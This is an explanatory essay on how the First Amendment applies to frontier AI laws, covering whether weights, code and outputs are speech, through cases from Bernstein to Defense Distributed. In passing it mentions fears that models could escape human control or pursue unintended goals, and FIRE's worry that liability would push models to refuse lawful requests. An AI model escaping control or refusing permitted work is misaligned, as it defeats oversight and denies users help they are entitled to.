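# First Amendment limits on regulating frontier AI: weights, outputs, licensing and disclosure

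## What a First Amendment challenge to an AI law involves

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech", and later rulings extended that ban to the states. It restricts only government, so a developer's decision not to release an AI model raises no constitutional question, but a statute, an agency's policy or even a single prosecution that stops the release might. Legislators have begun to write laws for the most capable AI models, partly because they fear that people could use them to build weapons or that the models could escape human control. Critics say some of these laws restrict speech. Whether they are right depends on a series of questions that courts developed in cases about newspapers, draft cards, rock concerts and video games.

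A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Statutes usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model responds well to what people give it. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. The output is what the model produces in response to a user's input, such as an essay, a picture, a program or a protein design.

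An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, divides an AI system into four parts: inputs, outputs, the algorithms that draw inferences, and the weights those inferences rely on. A safety law can regulate several of them at once. Suppose a legislature fears that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It can ban the developer from releasing the weights, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It can regulate outputs by requiring safeguards that make the model refuse. It can also require a public report on how the developer tested for the danger, which compels the developer to write something it might prefer not to. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of California's 2024 bill SB 1047, describes two objections from the bill's critics: that limits on sharing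 weights censor code, and that limits on outputs censor what a model may tell people.

### The order of questions

No single test decides every speech case. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide that Congress's own research staff wrote for legislators, sets out a typical sequence and warns that courts vary the number and order of the steps. For an AI law it comes to this:

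1. What does the law regulate: weights, outputs, research papers, the sale of a service, a developer's reports?
2. Does the First Amendment cover that activity at all?
3. If so, does the law apply because of the speech's subject or message?
4. Which test follows from the answer?
5. Does the law pass it?

The second question is whether the First Amendment covers the regulated activity. "Speech" includes photographs, films, publishing, an editor's choice of what to print, and conduct that plainly carries a message, such as burning a flag in protest. Other conduct is not covered. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York State officials used a general public health law against a bookshop, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, even though the shop sold books.

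If the First Amendment covers an activity, the government has to justify its law to a court. The activity is protected from that law only if the court finds the justification inadequate. Lawyers blur this distinction by using "protected" to mean either covered or protected in this sense. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, keeps the two ideas separate in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026). He argues that much chatbot output is speech and that courts and regulators still have ways to deal with the harm it does.

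The government can usually punish covered speech that falls into one of a few categories, such as fraud, defamation and true threats. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that speech that is unprotected when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from an AI, so a legislature could probably require developers to block extortion or false advertising. But he suspects that a law simply forbidding generative AI to produce unprotected speech would be too vague to enforce, because the doctrine is so complicated that no one could tell in advance what the law banned. The government also may not favour some messages over others within an unprotected category. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a ban on "fighting words", which are unprotected, because the ban reached only those that insulted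 people on grounds such as race or religion.

The third question is what triggers the law. A ban on all posters on lamp posts is content-neutral. A ban on political posters is content-based, and a ban on posters that criticise the mayor is viewpoint-based, which courts treat as the worst kind. AI laws are harder to sort. A rule that applies to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation looks content-neutral. A rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen can be seen as content-based, because it depends on what the explanation is about, or as a rule about a dangerous capability. Defenders of SB 1047 took the second view of weights. They argued that the bill restricted weights for what they do, and that weights express nothing.

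### The tests

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Few laws pass this test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state must identify an "actual problem" in need of solving. National security counts as a compelling interest, so a challenge to an AI law under this test would probably depend more on the government's evidence and the availability of less restrictive measures than on whether the goal was important enough.

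Intermediate scrutiny applies to most content-neutral laws. The government's interest need only be important or substantial, and the law may burden somewhat more speech than the least restrictive alternative would, but not much more than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld New York City's control of sound volume at a Central Park bandshell. The rule was content-neutral because the city wanted to reduce noise regardless of what was performed.

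The *O'Brien* test is the form of intermediate scrutiny for laws that regulate conduct and incidentally restrict expression. In 1968, the Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government had a substantial interest in keeping draft cards intact that was unrelated to suppressing anyone's opinion, and the law restricted expression no more than that interest required. The defenders of SB 1047 use the same reasoning when they compare AI safety rules to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is widely accepted as constitutional even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether a model is more like a bonfire or a printing press. For commercial speech, courts apply the *Central Hudson* test to restrictions on advertising and the more lenient *Zauderer* test to factual disclosures.

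Under all the heightened tests, the government must prove that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it. This is harder for AI safety laws, many of which aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. Courts do allow preventive rules, but they require evidence that the problem is serious and that the remedy would materially help.

Prior restraint and compelled speech are ways of burdening speech. *First Amendment 101* (2026), a primer from the American Civil Liberties Union, lists prior restraint among the burdens a court looks for before it chooses a level of scrutiny. A prior restraint stops speech before publication. The standard example is the English licensing of printers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the Crown decided what could be printed and who could print it. Courts are especially hostile to such schemes, but much less hostile to ordinary business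 and professional licences that protect health and safety. An AI licence has features of both.

Compelled speech is speech that a law forces someone to make or carry. Florida once required newspapers that criticised a political candidate to print the candidate's reply, and the Court struck the law down in 1974 because it took away the editors' choice of what to print.

### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

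A challenger has to decide how much of a law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, a developer argues that applying the law to its own conduct is unconstitutional. A win may leave the government free to enforce the law against everyone else. A facial challenge attacks the law itself, and a win can stop all enforcement.

The second kind of challenge is harder to win, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains. Outside speech cases, the challenger must usually show that the law has no valid application, or at least no "plainly legitimate sweep". The Court set a lower standard for speech cases because an overly broad law can frighten people into staying silent instead of going to court. In those cases, courts can strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, judged against the legitimate ones. In 2010, the Court struck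 down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty on this ground, since the ban could cover ordinary hunting videos as well as films of animal fights.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) made that lower standard much harder to meet in practice. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large internet platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court kept Florida's law on hold, and another ruled that Texas could enforce its own. The litigation had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but at the Supreme Court the justices asked how the laws affected Gmail's filters, Etsy's customer reviews or payments between friends on Venmo. The federal government's lawyer admitted having wondered whether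 the laws covered Gmail at all. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the appeals courts.

After *Moody*, a court hearing a facial challenge must determine everything the law regulates, decide which of its applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh them against the rest. The challenger must do most of that work, but the Congressional Research Service points out that strict and intermediate scrutiny put the burden of proof on the government, and the Court did not explain how to reconcile these requirements.

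This helps states defend AI laws. A law on frontier models governs chatbots, but it may also govern models that design proteins, and it may apply the same rules to paid services and open-weight releases. A trade group seeking to strike down the whole law would need evidence on all of these applications. The states' advantage shrinks when a law imposes the same requirement on everyone. Weeks after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a California law on online privacy. It found that one requirement raised the same First Amendment issue in every application, which made the comparison easy, and would probably fail strict scrutiny. Among AI rules, disclosure duties are the most likely to raise the same issue in every application.

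### Three kinds of AI rule

Approval before release, limits on publication and mandatory disclosure each raise a different constitutional problem, and one statute can contain all of them.

A rule of the first kind requires a developer to get the government's permission before it launches a model, as a drug company must before it sells a drug. Federal practice moved in this direction during 2026, without a statute. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, reported a June order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The scheme was voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it gave the government no authority to block a launch. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About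 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, was describing de facto licensing under a framework whose text the administration had not published. Bills pending in Congress would write an approval requirement into statute. The First Amendment also applies to informal government policies, so it covers the present arrangement, but a challenger would struggle to attack a framework without access to its text.

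Limits on publication restrict who may receive weights, research or certain outputs. Export controls can do this. In June 2026 the government imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company would disable both for all customers. A Minnesota law now before the courts limits outputs. It imposes liability for "nudification", the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, whatever the company knew or intended. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) wrote in November that the Eighth Circuit's review of the law may settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable.

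Mandatory disclosure laws require developers to give information to the public or a regulator. California requires AI companies to disclose what went into training their models. A federal district court refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to halt the law, and xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defends the law there as serving an important interest in transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also disclosure laws, and require reports on safety.

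### The scholars on each side

Free-speech scholars, who work mainly on the First Amendment, are based at law schools, think tanks such as AEI and TechFreedom, and advocacy groups such as the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). Safety-focused legal researchers work at law schools and at institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risk from AI.

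Many free-speech scholars see a familiar pattern in which a new medium appears, the public panics, and legislators ask for powers over it that no court would grant them over books. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, treats the video-game ruling in *Brown* as a safeguard against such demands. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A: Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases the case for protection on the public's right to receive information and on the developer's editorial choices in training a model. FIRE worries that a developer facing vague liability will make its model refuse lawful requests or cut back what it can do, which is less visible than a ban because users will never learn what they missed.

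Safety-focused researchers fear that AI regulation will come too late. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster. For example, the United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that anyone would get a second chance with an AI system that was smarter than humans and pursued unintended goals. They also fear that a court will strike down a badly drafted safety law, so they tell legislators to study the First Amendment before writing one.

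Members of both groups disagree among themselves. The legal scholar Alexander Tsesis, in a discussion recorded in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026), argues that the First Amendment exists for human expression and self-government and does not extend to machine output. Most of the free-speech advocates above would reject that position, but they also differ over how much room legislators have. Lyons thinks courts and regulators have meaningful tools, while TechFreedom, in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, finds the openings for state AI laws narrow and complains that legislatures keep missing them.

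On the safety side, the defenders of SB 1047 hold that AI output is generally not protected human expression, though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that a person uses a model to write, but not the model's weights. They expect a licensing scheme for models to survive in court. They are much less sure of their other proposal, which would let the government classify dangerous AI research as it classifies nuclear secrets, because they accept that courts would presume it unconstitutional.

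## Are source code and model weights speech?

The prediction that courts will leave weights unprotected rests on a few rulings about computer code, none of which involved AI. The earliest of these rulings date from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption software with munitions and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on a website counted as exporting because foreigners could download it.

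Those rulings distinguish source code from object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and other programmers can read it. Software then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the hardware executes. Weights resemble object code in that machines use them and people seldom look at them. Unlike object code, though, weights come from training rather than from translating something a person wrote.

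### The encryption and DVD cases

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised Snuffle, an encryption method. He described it in an academic paper, wrote it out as source code, and wanted to publish both. The State Department told him he needed its permission and then refused it for the paper as well as the code, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

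Bernstein sued and won. The district court held that the paper was speech, so the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It held that the source code was speech too, because a programming language is no less expressive than mathematical or musical notation. It also argued that even object code is a protected "language", because the compiled program still contains the text of the source.

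In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. It held that encryption source code is expressive as cryptographers use it. The evidence showed that they preferred source code for stating their ideas precisely and letting colleagues check them. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, and the panel answered that programmers write source code for people to analyse as well as for machines to run. The panel did not say how functional code would have to be before it lost coverage. It had no evidence about expressive uses of object code and gave no opinion on it. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) pointed out that this question was left undecided when it reached the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case thought encryption source code was a building tool, which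 academics might share to show what they had built but whose purpose was to encrypt messages.

The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore has no legal force. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein says the State Department settled and let Bernstein post the paper and the code, and Krause says the rehearing became moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same encryption rules because he wanted to post source code that showed how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means" of exchanging ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The *Bernstein* panel had looked at how cryptographers actually used source code, but the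 Sixth Circuit found it enough that people could use it expressively. Under its approach, a judge considers the code's practical function later, when applying intermediate scrutiny to the regulation. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules would pass.

In the third case, Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that decrypted films on DVD, in both source and object code. A federal copyright statute forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit asked who was communicating with whom. As Krause reads the opinion, a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. What a program communicates to its user is sometimes speech, but a user merely clicking a button to make the program work does not make it speech. Code that one programmer offers another is speech, whether source or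 object code, because it can convey information that a human understands. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute, which applied to Corley's program only because it could make a computer decrypt a film.

*Corley* is therefore the most useful of the three rulings for a developer who wants to publish weights. Rozenshtein says courts have wisely avoided repeating the *Bernstein* district court's view of object code, but *Corley* did extend First Amendment coverage to object code, at least for communication between programmers.

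*Junger* binds the federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and *Corley* binds those in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. *Bernstein* binds no court, even in California, where many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. It is also the decision that people in the software industry cite most. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, credits it with establishing code as speech. Rozenshtein thinks it supports the much more modest claim that something can be speech even if it is code.

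### Files for printing guns

The next round of litigation concerned Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for 3D-printing firearms, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator that has no serial number. The State Department first tried to stop publication through export controls. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to order the department to allow publication while the case went on, over a dissent that relied on *Corley*. The company later settled with the federal government. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article from the University of Richmond's law and technology journal, recounts how the fight then moved to the states. New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the state legislature made it a crime to give unlicensed people digital instructions for printing a gun.

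The company argued that all computer code is protected expression. After years of dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, a district court dismissed it in 2023 because the complaint did not explain what the files were or what they expressed. The company declined the court's offer to let it add those facts.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously affirmed the dismissal. Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but that nobody may assume it does, because code is inherently functional. The person claiming protection has to show that the particular use the law burdens communicates ideas. Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment altogether. To decide, a court considers:

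- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- its purpose;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. Krause reasoned that playing and composing music are always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. The court preferred to compare code to an aeronautical chart, which conveys a great deal of information but which a pilot uses much like a compass. Courts have treated such charts as products.

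The complaint alleged that the gun files "do not self-execute" and are "mere information stores". The same is true of weights, which do nothing until someone loads them into a program on suitable hardware. The Third Circuit found that description insufficient, but it left open whether gun files are speech because the complaint listed file formats and did not specify which ones a printer could use or what ideas they conveyed.

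Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is partly fair, because the Third Circuit had never before held that code could be speech. But the decision makes First Amendment coverage harder to get than *Junger* did, and a developer has to start proving coverage in the complaint.

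Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to adopt *Junger*'s order of analysis, in which code's function matters only when a court decides whether the government may regulate it. The petition points out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech before asking whether the government may punish them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because threats and incitement work by frightening or persuading people who understand them, while a file can operate a printer without anyone understanding or believing it. The petition's objection about timing is stronger, since under the five factors a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology may need something close to expert testimony before the case has properly begun.

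Defense Distributed also reports that a federal district court in Florida adopted the five factors within about two weeks and denied another plaintiff temporary relief for lack of facts. According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to answer the petition, but the Court requested an answer, and the state filed one on November 25. As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

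### Weights as instructions to a machine

The law professor Orin Kerr made an early objection to treating all code as speech when he criticised *Junger* in 2000. He gave the example of a new padlock, whose designer can best explain how it works by letting someone take it apart. By *Junger*'s reasoning, the padlock would then be an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. But everything communicates information about itself in this sense, and even robbing a bank teaches an observer how to rob one. If that were enough, the First Amendment would apply to all conduct, so a court must require more than the capacity to inform. Krause adopted the argument and illustrated it with Kerr's bank robbery example.

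Rozenshtein quotes the padlock passage and applies its idea to AI: code counts as speech when people use it as they use other forms of communication and its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He argues that weights fail this test because their main use is to make a computer perform inference, which means running the model on an input to get an output, and because they are useless for conversation, even among experts. He prints the source code of a toy model beside a list of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer would learn nothing from the weights, and a real model has billions of them.

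In a Lawfare defence of SB 1047, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that nobody writes the weights. Salib makes the same two claims in a law-review article, where he says that AI systems learn their own code and that the result is too complex for any human to interpret. If both claims are right, the weights lack the speaker and the audience of ordinary communication, because no author chose the numbers and no reader could learn anything from them.

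One might object that raw scientific data are also unreadable, yet the First Amendment may still protect them. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the training data, but replies that people use weights to make a machine do something, and hardly ever as a description of the world.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions to this argument. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept people from using a model at all, just as a state could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech. He considers this a minor problem because most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights. That seems to dismiss too quickly the interest of users who want a model that no company can alter or withdraw, but their interest does not make the weights themselves speech. Someone might also publish weights as a protest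 against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply as it did when O'Brien burned his draft card, and the government would probably win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest.

### Weights as encoded speech

The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) gave the fullest reply three months later, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He first argues that weights are not instructions. Computer scientists distinguish an algorithm, which tells a machine what to do, from the data it operates on. In a language model, algorithms perform the calculations while the weights usually stay fixed. Courts have treated distributing instructions as expressive conduct, which the government can regulate under the *O'Brien* test. If weights are data, Paradis argues, the question is what they represent.

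Paradis argues that a language model's weights represent an enormous body of human writing, and that the model therefore consists of speech in encoded form. Paradis does not extend the argument to models trained on Go moves or protein shapes, which would have whatever protection scientific data have. Developers of a language model choose which texts to include and how much to emphasize each one, so that the model represents the world as they want it to. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would behave very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Copyright law protects a compiler's choices of selection and arrangement, and the Supreme Court has long protected editorial judgment, most recently in *Moody*, where the majority said that compiling other people's speech is expressive.

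Nobody can read model weights directly, but the same is true of the data on a compact disc. Electronic speech travels as etched pits, pulses of light or radio waves, and software has to decode it before a person can see or hear anything. Digital photographs are lists of numbers too. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny.

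The distinction between instructions and data is sound computer science, but it isn't enough to support Paradis's argument. Many language models run on nearly the same inference software, and replacing one set of weights with another may turn a program that translates French into one that writes computer viruses. Most of the difference between models' abilities is in the weights, whether they are called instructions or data. The aeronautical chart that the Third Circuit discussed is also data, yet Krause classed it with the compass.

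### What decoding recovers

The comparison with a compact disc does defeat the simple argument that the First Amendment doesn't cover weights because people can't read them in raw form. By that test, it wouldn't cover an e-book either. Rozenshtein's point that weights are impossible to understand without running them or analysing them by computer therefore cannot be decisive. Coverage depends on what a person gets after decoding the file.

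Decoding a music file reproduces the recorded song, whereas running a language model generates new text that depends on the prompt and may appear nowhere in the training data. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about four bytes each, the training text was about 60 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times the size of the model. Ordinary compression programs shrink English text by a factor of less than ten if they have to restore it exactly. Models do memorise some passages, usually ones that occur many times in the training data, and can repeat them word for word. But most of the text is lost, and the weights mainly hold statistical patterns that the model uses to write something else.

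Paradis concedes that language models abstract from their sources much more than a compression format does, and that they generally do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. Existing doctrine does not require discrete ideas, because it protects instrumental music and even nonsense. But composers and nonsense poets make works for an audience to experience, while people download weights to use them. If weights are valuable to a listener because of their decoded output, then the case for covering them depends on whether that output is speech and whether users have a right to it. The comparison to a compact disc does not resolve this, because nobody doubts that the music on a disc is speech.

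### From the training set to the weights

Paradis also argues that if the texts are expressive and choosing them is expressive, the model should have no less protection than the sum of its parts. But a product made from protected material is not always protected. Training a spam filter on a hundred thousand newspaper articles, for example, does not make the filter expressive. *Moody* concerned platforms that show readers the posts they select, whereas a model's users never see the selected texts. Users might infer something about the selection from the model's answers, but much else affects those answers, including later training in which developers reward some responses and discourage others. Some of that training uses no body of human writing in the ordinary sense. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a program, software checks whether the result works, and the weights change accordingly.

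Still, a developer's choices about what a model should be like can be expressive, and some laws would target them. Paradis gives the example of China, where officials audit training data and models' answers for political content. An American law that banned models trained on one network's transcripts would surely be unconstitutional, but a court could strike it down without holding that weights are speech. *R.A.V.*, the case on fighting words, forbids viewpoint discrimination even within unprotected speech, and Krause reads *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) in a similar way. In that case, the Supreme Court assumed that pharmacy records were a commodity and still struck down a law restricting their sale, because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The best examples for Paradis's position therefore show that viewpoint discrimination is forbidden, but not that a rule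 triggered by a model's ability to help make a pathogen burdens the developer's choice of texts.

### Whether people can learn to read weights

The claim that no human can read weights was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. The defence of SB 1047 noted that leading experts had needed months, and a great deal of computation, to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions. When a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally represents Texas before it arrives at Austin. But six months later, Mark and Scher wrote that the people who study the insides of models largely do not understand how the models work. Still, further research could overturn the claim that "no human can even read" weights, so a legal argument that depends on it is fragile.

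Being able to read a model's weights would help someone claiming protection less than one might expect, for the reason Kerr's padlock illustrates. A locksmith can learn how a lock works by taking it apart, and a biologist can learn what a bacterium's genes do by sequencing it, but nobody has sent either of them a message. Much of what researchers discover inside a model would surprise the developer who trained it, so reading it there is different from receiving a message from the developer. Rozenshtein's point about use is therefore stronger than the point about legibility, and a court that wants its reasoning to last would do better to rely on use.

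Progress in interpretability could still change the facts in particular cases. *Corley* extended coverage to object code because programmers could get information from it. If researchers come to exchange weights to show one another how a model reasons, they will be using them somewhat as Bernstein's colleagues used source code. The Third Circuit's factors include who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. A scientist who publishes a small annotated model to demonstrate a finding would therefore have a respectable claim, much stronger than that of a company that publishes a frontier model for customers to run, even if the two files were of the same type.

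### Protecting the algorithms but not the weights

Mark and Scher, like Paradis, separate a model's weights from its algorithms, but they reach the opposite result. Paradis thinks regulation of the weights deserves strict scrutiny, while regulation of the algorithms usually gets the weaker *O'Brien* test. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Engineers write, discuss and improve training and inference algorithms as text, and universities teach them, but nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one.

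Mark and Scher use the analogy of a skyscraper, whose design has expressive parts, such as the architecture, and functional parts, such as the lift shafts and fire exits. Plans for the fire exits communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but this does not give the exits First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts are harder to separate than a building's. They answer that the weights are still statistical representations that instruct a machine, however expressive the results. This is a reasonable answer about the weights, but the outputs need separate treatment. Mark and Scher also suggest that algorithms in a commercial product may raise different concerns from Bernstein's academic work, so they do not treat the protection of algorithms as absolute.

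MIRI's page for Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the paper as a mentored project outside the supervising team's expertise and a starting point for further work. That caution is warranted, because the paper makes two errors. It wrongly describes Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, and it says the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, although the panel gave no opinion on that question. The second error matters more, because Mark and Scher's main support from case law is the comparison between weights and object code. The Third Circuit's ruling, which came five months after their paper, supports them better than *Bernstein* does.

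Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion about weights, arguing that sharing them is conduct because they are predominantly functional and people do not use them as a medium of communication. They would address outputs separately, through the rights of listeners. They also note that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that thieves may want to steal or misuse. This adds little on the constitutional question, since an unpublished novel is also valuable and can be stolen.

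The Third Circuit excluded "purely functional" code, but Trevino and Nikolich say only that weights are predominantly functional, and Rozenshtein says "solely" near the start of the essay and "primarily" later. A developer who proved some real expressive use might therefore get past the coverage stage in the Third Circuit, even if functional uses were far more common. That win would have limited effect, because the court focuses on the particular use that a law burdens.

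### A script, its weights and a paper

Suppose a graduate student trains a small language model to find security flaws in software. The student has a 200-line Python training script, a two-gigabyte weights file, and a twelve-page paper explaining the method and results. The state fears that criminals will use the model to break into computers, so it criminalizes giving any of the three items to a person without a licence.

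Everyone in this debate accepts that the First Amendment covers the paper, so the state would have to defend a prior restraint on scientific publication. Courts and scholars disagree about the script and the weights, as the table below shows. None of these courts considered a model's weights, so their entries in the last column are inferred from what they said about code.

| Authority | Training script | Weights |
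|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* panel (no legal force) | Speech, if researchers use such code to express their ideas | Open, since the panel gave no opinion even on object code |
| *Junger* | Speech | Open, since the ruling concerned source code |
| *Corley* | Speech when the student offers it to other programmers | Speech only if they convey information that a person can understand |
| Third Circuit (Krause) | Speech if the student shows an expressive use | Same test, much harder to pass |
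| Rozenshtein | Speech | Generally not speech |
| Paradis | Usually instructions, under the *O'Brien* test | Pure speech, under strict scrutiny |
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected | Not protected |
| Trevino and Nikolich | No stated position | Conduct |

The student should have little difficulty showing that the script meets the Third Circuit's test. The student could allege in the complaint that the script is readable Python, that its comments explain each choice, and that other researchers study it to understand and criticise the method. It would help to attach the script, or at least to describe it in more detail than Defense Distributed described its files.

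Whether the First Amendment covers the weights depends largely on why the student publishes them. If the paper claims that a certain group of weights detects one common programming error, and the student posts the file with notes so that colleagues can check, this is close to the peer review that impressed the *Bernstein* panel. If the student instead uploads the same file to a download site with a button labelled "scan any website", most people who download it will want to run it. Neither Kerr nor the Third Circuit would treat their curiosity about how it works as enough to bring the file under the First Amendment. An as-applied challenge could succeed in the first situation and leave the law in force for the second.

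The three items also differ in what a ban would achieve. Banning only the weights of a model this small would accomplish little, because anyone with the script, similar data and a rented computer could train a close substitute. The state would also have to suppress the script and perhaps the paper, where its legal position is weakest. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than most people could afford, so the script is of little use to them without the weights. A legislature that restricts only weights therefore has its best legal arguments in the cases where the restriction would be most effective.

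## Does anyone speak when a model produces an output?

Even if a court decided that weights are not speech, it could still face a hard question about whether the text they produce is protected. A law that makes a model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent regulates sentences, and people learn from, argue with and act on a model's sentences as they do with other writing. But the First Amendment protects people's freedom to communicate, and it is not obvious that any person communicates when a chatbot writes a paragraph. The possible speakers are the model, the developer and the user. Readers may also have a separate right to receive the paragraph, even if nobody spoke it.

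### What makes someone a speaker

Courts usually have to ask whether anyone is speaking only when the supposed speech is an act, since written words have a writer. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a student had hung an American flag from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court considered whether he intended to convey a particular message and whether people who saw the flag were likely to understand it. The Court relaxed the first requirement in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a St Patrick's Day parade. It said that a speaker needs no narrow, easily summarised message, since otherwise the First Amendment would not protect Jackson Pollock's paintings.

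Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that chatbots pass the test easily, because it would be strange to protect a silent armband but not words that answer someone's question. That is persuasive about whether people will understand an output, but the test also depends on what someone intended. Lyons calls the search for a human speaker unnecessary because courts already protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech. But a human wrote the words in all of those cases, even if nobody could say who. The cases show that courts can protect speech without identifying its author, but they don't establish that speech with no human author is protected.

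The speaker must also have First Amendment rights. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have none, even if they are affiliates of American ones.

### The model

In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that existing doctrine posed surprisingly few barriers to free-speech rights for a sufficiently sophisticated AI. Such a system, they said, could supply information and help people find the truth, and if it had desires or emotions, its own autonomy might matter too. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), replies that everything they say about AI is also true of Belgians, who have no First Amendment rights in Belgium. Animals have no First Amendment rights either, and in 1983 a federal appeals court rejected the free-speech claim of a talking cat named Blackie.

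Salib acknowledges that the law could change, but extending rights to software would raise questions that no earlier extension of rights did. One is whether an identical copy of a model that sued and lost could bring the same case again.

Few people now argue that the model itself speaks. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023), one of the best-known arguments for protecting outputs, begins by saying that AI programs have no self to express. If an output is protected speech, the protection has to come from a human being's rights.

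### Why the developer may not be speaking

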